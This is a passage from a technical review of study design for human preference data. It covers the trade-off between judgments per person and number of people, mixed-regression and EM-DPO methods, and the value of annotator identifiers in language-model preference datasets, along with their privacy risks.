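Annotation studies also have to choose between more items and more responses per item, and the evidence is mixed. In simulations based on seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible comparisons between models than spreading the same budget over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that spreading labels over more items was better for predicting how a panel of annotators would label items at all 15 budgets, and significantly so at 14. A second label on the same item helped, but a third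 helped less. On one dataset, the first additional label reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the next by 0.221.

The two results disagree at least partly because they serve different goals. Comparing models by how well they match the spread of human opinion requires knowing that spread for each item, while predicting labels across a whole collection requires some information about as many items as possible. Neither result determines how many items each person should judge, because an item's responses can come from people who judge nothing else.

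Researchers often plan choice experiments with a rule of thumb from Bryan Orme. In its usual form, the number of people times tasks per person times options per task, divided by the largest number of levels of any attribute, should be at least 500. Under this rule, 400 people with three tasks each are as good as 100 people with twelve, because only the product counts. *Are consumers ready to pay extra for crowd-shipping e-groceries and why?* (2023) used Orme's method to plan for 200 to 250 respondents with nine tasks each, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes a survey platform that builds the rule into its sample-size estimates. The rule does not account for differences between people, the B in the variance formula, or for whether the answers can identify types.

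To estimate how often people choose each option from each set, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) collected 4,099 choices from 2,135 people, with at most two choices per person. The two sets a person saw shared only the outside option, to prevent learning. None of these choice experiments compared different ways of dividing the same total number of choices among people.

### Combining short and long sessions

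People need not all give the same number of judgments. Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression*, analyze a combination of many small datasets and a few larger ones. In terms of preferences, each dataset is a person who gives numerical ratings to items described by d features, and each of r types has its own weights on those features. Their method has three steps:

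1. Use people with at least two answers to estimate a table of second moments. Its r strongest patterns span all the types' weights, which reduces the problem from d dimensions to r.
2. Take the people with longer sessions, group them by the distance between their estimated weights in this smaller space, and estimate each group's weights.
3. Assign people with short sessions to the group under which their answers are most likely, then re-estimate the weights from everyone assigned to each group.

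Ignoring logarithmic factors, step 2 needs about r^1.5 people with √r answers each if the types are distinct enough. The people in steps 1 and 3 can give far fewer answers each, as long as they give about dr² in total. By contrast, existing methods needed exponentially many people if everyone gave only one answer. The number of long sessions in step 2 does not depend on the desired accuracy, because they only provide a rough starting point. Adding short sessions in step 3 improves accuracy.

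The method can fail badly if the dataset contains a few outliers or if the long sessions are slightly too short. *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches* (Kong, Somani and colleagues, 2020) fixes both problems, so the sessions in step 2 can be as short as about log r answers if there are enough sessions. Robustness to outliers would matter for preference data too, since some annotators click at random.

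These guarantees assume numerical answers from a linear model, so they do not carry over directly to comparisons. If 200 people give 30 judgments each and 2,000 people give three each, the total is still 12,000 judgments. For the two types with win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the standard errors are then 0.020 for the share and 0.0071 and 0.0091 for the win probabilities. All three are slightly smaller than when 1,200 people give ten judgments each.

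The mixed design loses this advantage if recruiting is expensive. If recruiting a person costs as much as five judgments, the design's 2,200 people bring its total cost to the equivalent of 23,000 judgments. For the same money, 1,533 people could give ten judgments each, which would reduce the standard error of the share to 0.019 and estimate the win probabilities at least as well.

Long sessions are still useful for checking conditional independence and whether people's types change, although fatigue limits their length.

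The researcher should assign people to long and short sessions at random. If people choose their own session length, those who volunteer for 30 judgments may have different preferences from those who don't, and the types the researcher finds may not fit everyone else.

The analysis also has to weight people properly. In the mixed design, the 200 people with long sessions supply 812,000 triples and the other 2,000 people supply one each. Averaging over triples would give those 200 people more than 99% of the weight in the estimated shares. Maximum likelihood handles sessions of different lengths automatically, and so does EM, because it counts each person once when estimating the shares.

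### Choosing a split with a pilot and a simulation

A pilot with long sessions provides the numbers needed for planning. *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025) used a pilot of 145 people to estimate preferences before designing its main survey, in which each person made six choices. That study was choosing which options to show people, but the same approach works for the number of judgments:

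1. Decide which quantity matters most, how accurate it has to be, and what recruiting a person and collecting a judgment cost.
2. Run a pilot with, say, 150 people who give 20 or 30 judgments each.
3. If the quantity is an average, estimate W by averaging p̂(1 − p̂) · ℓ/(ℓ − 1) over people, where p̂ is a person's observed rate. Subtract W/ℓ from the variance of the observed rates to get B, and use the formula for the best ℓ. For instance, if W is 0.16 and the observed rates have a variance of 0.094 with 20 judgments each, B is 0.086.
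4. If the quantity concerns types, fit them to the pilot data. List several splits that cost the same, such as 3, 6, 10, 20 and 30 judgments per person.
5. For each split, simulate a few hundred datasets from the fitted types, including who answers which pairs. Run the whole planned analysis on each, including the choice of the number of types.
6. Compare the errors in the quantity that matters, and count how often the analysis finds the wrong number of types.

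In step 5, each fit should start the way it will in the real study, because starting from the true parameters hides the risk of stopping at a local maximum.

The simulation should include populations whose types are harder to recover than the pilot suggests. A small pilot tends to exaggerate the difference between types, so one version should move their win probabilities closer together. Others could add a type with a 5% share, or let people's later answers drift towards 50–50 to imitate fatigue. If two splits do about equally well, the one with more judgments per person is safer for recovering types, because it leaves spare answers for testing the model. If the average matters more, it is safer to use more people.

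## What annotator identifiers make possible in preference datasets for language models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers usually have a model write two responses to a prompt and ask a person to pick the better one. They then either fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to score well on it, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly to favor the preferred responses. Both methods use the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not the identity of the person who chose. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect these datasets without recording who made each choice.

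Without annotator identifiers, the data show only how often people chose each response, so two equally large camps with opposite tastes look like a population of indifferent people. Analysts also can't test a model on people whose answers weren't used to train it, correct standard errors for the similarity among one person's answers, or delete the answers of someone who withdraws consent. An arbitrary code for each person is enough, as long as it appears on all of that person's judgments.

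### Which public datasets keep the link

The best-known public dataset is Anthropic's helpful–harmless data from 2022, which pairs a chosen conversation with a rejected one and has no annotator codes. Google's DICES (2023) contains safety ratings for two sets of chatbot conversations, one of 350 and one of 990. In PRISM (2024), people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the responses. In MultiPref (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, four people judged each pair of responses. In Meta's Community Alignment (2025), people in five countries chose among four responses, and Nvidia's HelpSteer3 (2025) contains up to three opinions on each pair. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, released some of its votes in 2023. The counts below are rounded, and some depend on which people the publishers filtered out.

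| Dataset | Codes released | People | Judgments per person | Overlap between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful–harmless | no | unknown | cannot be linked | unknown |
| DICES, 350 conversations | yes | 123 | 350 | everyone rates everything |
| DICES, 990 conversations | yes | 173 | about 400 | 60 to 70 people per conversation |
| PRISM | yes | 1,400 | about 6 conversations | almost none, because people write their own prompts |
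| MultiPref | yes | over 200 | under 200 | four people per pair |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release | yes | 13,000 | 2.5 | almost none |
| Community Alignment | yes | 3,200 | about 60 | at least ten people for some prompts |
| HelpSteer3 | no | unknown | cannot be linked | up to three people per pair |

Of the datasets with annotator identifiers, only Chatbot Arena averages fewer than three judgments per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a later collection with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, or 2.7 each. Analysts can exclude users with fewer than three votes, but then the types they find describe only frequent visitors.

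Three linked judgments are not always enough in practice. The smaller DICES set comes closest to the designs in the theorems because everyone answers the same questions, but a type with a 5% share would have only six members. MultiPref has too little overlap in the pairs people judge. If 200 people each judge 200 of 10,000 pairs, the expected number who judge both of any two given pairs is 0.08, so the table of second moments is almost empty.

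PRISM and Community Alignment show several responses at once. The comparisons within one screen come from a single ranking, so it is safer to treat them as one composite answer. Most PRISM participants judge at least three conversations, but two participants rarely judge the same responses. To combine answers from different people, an analyst therefore has to describe the responses by shared features, such as length or tone, or by the model that wrote them.

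### Training one model per hidden group

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine DPO with the EM algorithm. Their method, EM-DPO, works as follows:

1. Make K copies of the starting language model, one for each suspected type, and give the types equal shares.
2. Calculate each annotator's weight for every type with the E-step described earlier, using the probabilities that the copies assign to all of that person's choices. A copy's reward for a response is the logarithm of how much more likely the response is under that copy than under the starting model.
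3. Update the shares as usual, then retrain each copy with DPO, counting every choice by its annotator's weight for that type, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is impossible without annotator codes. With only one choice per code, the algorithm would still run but would have no correlations between answers to learn from.

The method also assumes that prompts are unrelated to types, as when a company assigns prompts at random. In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, people write their own prompts. If people of one type ask mostly about politics and people of another mostly about code, the prompt is evidence of a person's type, which step 2 ignores. The analyst could let the type shares depend on the topic.

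A company may want to release one model instead of K. Chidambaram and colleagues define a type's regret as the reward that type assigns to its own model minus the reward it assigns to the single model. Their procedure trains the single model in rounds, and after each round it gives more weight to annotators whose likely type has the largest regret. The final model is meant to keep the worst-off type's regret small, and it can be used without knowing the user's type.

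Shirali et al. (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, conclude that a single model should aim for the average reward across types, but that learning this target requires information about the annotators. A little information helps somewhat. With feedback from every type, a learner can find the best policy as the data grow, but no method that trains directly on the choices does this while using data efficiently.

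A short calculation suggests why knowing annotators' types is valuable and why using that knowledge can take a lot of data. Suppose there are two equally common types, and one member of each judges the same pair. If they pick the first response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, both pick it 27% of the time and both reject it 7% of the time. The ratio, 27/7, is the product of the two types' odds, 9 and 3/7. Half its logarithm, about 0.67, is the average difference in reward between the responses. The estimate from the anonymous win rate of 60% would be 0.41. But the agreement-based estimate uses only the cases in which the types agree, which is a third of them here. With ten nearly indifferent types, all ten would agree 0.2% of the time.

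### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues also ask whether researchers need annotator identifiers. They assume that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that vary across people. They prove that one anonymous comparison per person cannot identify the distribution of weights, again using an example of two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences. If each person instead chooses once among three responses, a theorem from econometrics shows that the distribution can be identified.

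Choices among three responses can reveal differences in preference that pairwise win rates don't show. Suppose half the people assign three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, only 12% pick the middle response, compared with 33% under indifference.

The theorem requires responses whose features vary widely. With a short, fixed list of items, two populations can be indistinguishable even from choices among three items, as in the earlier example with types of unequal size.

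According to the abstract, binary comparisons are insufficient for any finite number of answers per user, but the proof covers only the case of one answer per user. Two comparisons linked to the same person are enough to distinguish the camps in the proof from indifferent people. For linear utilities with weights of a fixed length, Ge and colleagues' result implies that two are enough for any distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues report that three-way choices performed better than pairs in their experiments.

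Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without types. They assume that people's utilities for n responses follow a multivariate normal distribution. Its correlations show whether people who like one response tend to like another, so a developer needs them to predict a person's new choice from their old ones. They prove that for three or more responses, infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise win rates. They also prove that best-of-three choices determine the distribution, up to shifts and rescaling that never affect a choice.

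Suppose half of a population wants a short answer and half a long one, and a researcher offers two nearly identical short answers and a long one. If people are indifferent between the short ones, every pair splits evenly. Offered all three, 50% pick the long answer and 25% pick each short one. If the three utilities were independent, each answer would get a third of the choices. Annotator identifiers let the researcher detect this difference from pairs. A person who compares the long answer with each short one almost always picks the long answer both times or neither time, whereas with independent utilities people would do so only two thirds of the time.

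Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of n²/ε² choices to estimate all the correlations to within ε, where n is the number of responses across all prompts. Their method matches this rate in n and ε, up to logarithmic factors. A dataset with 100,000 responses would therefore need on the order of ten billion choices even at ε = 1. Their guarantee also contains a factor of γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. Three responses have six orderings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10^18. The proof is probably very loose here, but it gives no usable sample size. In practice, the correlations have to come from features that the responses share.

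Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the idea on real ratings and rankings. They sampled six items that a person had rated or ranked, then used the person's ordering of four to predict which of the other two the person preferred. They report better personalization from three-way choices. A rival method, which fills in the missing entries in a table of people by items, needed many observations per user to learn the distribution of choices in the population.

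Three-way choices can replace annotator identifiers when the aim is to describe the population and the analyst trusts the formula for utilities. But they don't give a developer a second answer from the same person to check that formula against.

### Predicting what one person will choose

Identifiers also let a developer adapt a model to individuals. *P-GenRM* (2026) is a reward model that judges responses for a particular user on the basis of that user's earlier choices. On Chatbot Arena data, its accuracy depended on the number of earlier choices as follows:

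| Earlier choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% ± 2.7 |
| 2 | 64.6% ± 2.1 |
| 3 | 72.7% ± 1.9 |
| 4 | 72.5% ± 1.6 |

The jump at three choices differs from the similar theoretical minimum for recovering two types, because Kruskal's theorem concerns a population's types with unlimited people, while this experiment tests predictions for individual users. *P-GenRM* explains the jump informally, saying that three choices are the fewest that show whether someone is consistent. Adding up to 125 prototypes (shared profiles of typical users) raised accuracy to at most 74.3%, a gain no larger than the margin of error.

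*PAL* (2024) represents each user as a weighted mix of a few prototypes, so a new user requires only a new set of weights. On synthetic data with diverse tastes, several prototypes were 7% more accurate than one. But with too few judgments per user, modeling diverse tastes reduced accuracy. A developer who has annotator identifiers but only two or three judgments per annotator may do better with a shared model or a few types.

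*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) presents a method that learns features of responses from many raters, then fits weights on those features for each new user. It tests the method on 500 users who had not contributed to training, with preferences simulated from 13 features. Many combinations of these features can explain the same few choices. Even if each feature could only be wanted or unwanted, there would be 8,192 combinations, and since each comparison has two outcomes, telling them all apart would take at least 13 comparisons.

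### Unreliable annotators or a minority type

Annotator identifiers are also useful to a method that treats all disagreement as error. *RE-PO* (2025) assumes one shared preference and gives each annotator a reliability η, the probability that their label matches it. If the shared model assigns probability p to the chosen response being better, the label has probability pη + (1 − p)(1 − η). An EM algorithm estimates the probability that each label is correct and sets η to the average of these probabilities over the annotator's labels.

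Estimating each annotator's reliability helps with people who click at random, but it can misrepresent a minority. Suppose the shared model is 90% sure which response is better on every question, and an annotator sincerely prefers the other one every time. If the annotator's reliability starts at 0.9 and the shared model stays fixed, successive updates lower it to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.012. Once it falls below 0.5, the model treats the annotator's choices as evidence for the opposite preference, so a dissenter's choices strengthen the majority view.

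Fitting two preference types to answers linked by annotator would separate a dissenter from someone who clicks at random. When we code the answers by response features, the dissenter's answers are strongly correlated with each other, while the random clicker's are uncorrelated. Developers should make this comparison before discarding or reversing anyone's labels.

### Other ways to record disagreement

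A dataset may have several raters per item but no annotator identifiers. If a fraction p of people pick the first of two responses, two different raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), whatever the reason for the split. The extra raters therefore only give a more precise estimate of p, which is a first moment.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what can lie behind a given split. Three populations in which 70% of answers favor the first response illustrate it:

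| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks it with probability 0.7 | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick it, 30% never do | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick it, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% |

They prove that the gap between how often different people disagree and how often one person's repeated answers disagree is half the variance across people of each person's average answer, with answers coded as ±1. A developer can estimate how much of a split is lasting disagreement by asking some annotators the same question twice. Letting people answer "no preference" directly measures how often they would otherwise guess. In synthetic tests with three kinds of population, only combining repeats with a "no preference" option reliably showed whether disagreement came from noise, lasting differences between people or missing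 preferences. The guarantee requires about 9,000 repeats for a single question in that setup, but the tests used at most 64.

Repeating a question or adding raters gives information only about that question. Suppose ten raters split 5–5 over whether a joke improves an answer and 5–5 over whether a warning does. Without annotator identifiers, we can't tell whether the people who like jokes dislike warnings or whether the two tastes are unrelated. A developer choosing one response style for each type needs to know how these tastes are correlated, and adding raters to either question doesn't show that.

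Demographic labels let researchers link judgments on different items only by group, not by person. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, who pick a given response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and 60% of younger people but 40% of older people belong to the first type. The response then wins 58% of the time among younger people and 42% among older people. The 80-point difference between types shrinks to a 16-point difference between age groups, and age group accounts for only 4% of the variance in people's probability of picking the response.

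A label such as age can replace a third judgment if it affects answers only through a person's type. In this example, age separates the types by 20 points, while another comparison separates them by 80. By the earlier sample-size calculation, using age instead of the third judgment requires about 16 times as many people to estimate the shares equally well. Age may also affect answers directly, in which case the analyst will recover the wrong types.

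Graded answers carry more information than plain choices. If utilities are linear, one graded answer per person can identify the whole distribution of tastes. Without such an assumption about the form of utility, a rating is still only one measurement. People also use rating scales differently, so a generous rater may look like a separate preference type.

### Re-identification and consent

Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous if each person's entries stay linked. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches under numeric codes, and within days New York Times reporters had traced one code to a woman in Georgia. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight film ratings with approximate dates are enough to single out 99% of the subscribers in a dataset Netflix had released, even if two of the ratings are wrong.

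Preference data carry the same risk. Suppose 200 annotators each judge 200 of 10,000 pairs, and a colleague knows three of the pairs that one of them judged. The expected number of other annotators who judged the same three is 0.0016. The colleague can almost certainly find that person's identifier and read their other 197 answers, which may concern religion or politics. Prompts that people write themselves are even more revealing, since they can mention a job, an illness or a town.

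Annotators should know before they start that their answers will stay linked, and which personal details the publisher will release with them. If an annotator later withdraws, the publisher can use their identifier to find and delete all their judgments. Copies that others have already downloaded and models already trained on the answers are harder to correct.

#### Linking fewer answers

A publisher can split each person's record into blocks and give each block a new code. In the earlier budget example, 400 people gave 30 judgments each, and two types picked the longer response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Splitting the records changes the standard errors as follows:

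| Judgments under each code | Share of the larger type | Win probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.025 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.0078 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.021 |

Blocks of ten lose little here, and anyone who identifies the person behind a block learns only ten of their answers. The publisher should fill the blocks at random and remove timestamps and other clues that would let someone rejoin them. The analyst has to account for the 1,200 codes coming from 400 people. Treating each code as a separate person would give a standard error of 0.021 for the share instead of 0.029.

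Another option is for the publisher to give one code to each small panel of people who all answer the same questions, and to release only the panel's totals. The panel totals for two questions have the same correlation as one person's answers to them. But there are fewer panels than people. With weak correlations, panels of four need about four times as many people as individual codes to measure second moments equally well, and about 16 times as many for third moments.

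#### Releasing moments alone

The publisher could also keep the individual records private and release the averages of products of two and three answers. These are enough for the tensor method described earlier, but they don't allow an analyst to hold out whole people, fit a model with drifting types, or check for dependence among more than three answers.

Averages can also leak information if few people contribute to each one. Differential privacy, the standard formal protection, adds enough noise to hide whether any one person took part. Someone with three judgments affects a single third-order moment, while someone with 30 affects 4,060, so the noise in every entry has to be about 64 times as large. A publisher can limit the noise by using only a few judgments from each person.

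For text, the moments have to concern features of responses, because specific responses rarely recur. The publisher must choose those features in advance, and later researchers can't replace them with better ones. Under Ge and colleagues' linear model, the first two moments of people's tastes are enough to choose a response that balances average utility against its variation across people. Choosing a set of responses so that most people like at least one can take many more. Their guarantee for such a set uses 2Bd/ε moments, where d is the number of features, B the largest utility and ε the tolerated loss. With ten features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 moments, far more than anyone could estimate or publish.

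### People who stop answering

Linked judgments require people to keep answering, and those who quit early may differ from those who stay. Suppose two types are equally common, and after each question 30% of the remaining people of the first type quit, compared with 10% of the second. Then 49% of the first type and 81% of the second give at least three answers, so the first type makes up 38% of that group instead of 50%.

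Dropping everyone with fewer than three answers biases the estimated share of each type if some types quit sooner than others. Keeping them helps, but standard EM still treats the number of answers as uninformative. The analyst can correct this by also modeling when each person quits. The E-step then multiplies each type's weight by the probability that a member of that type would quit when this person did. This correction assumes that the person's type, rather than passing annoyance with a particular prompt, explains both the quitting and the answers.

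A preference dataset can show who left early if its publisher includes everyone who started, with the number of questions each person saw. If the publisher releases only completed sessions, nothing in the remaining answers shows who left.
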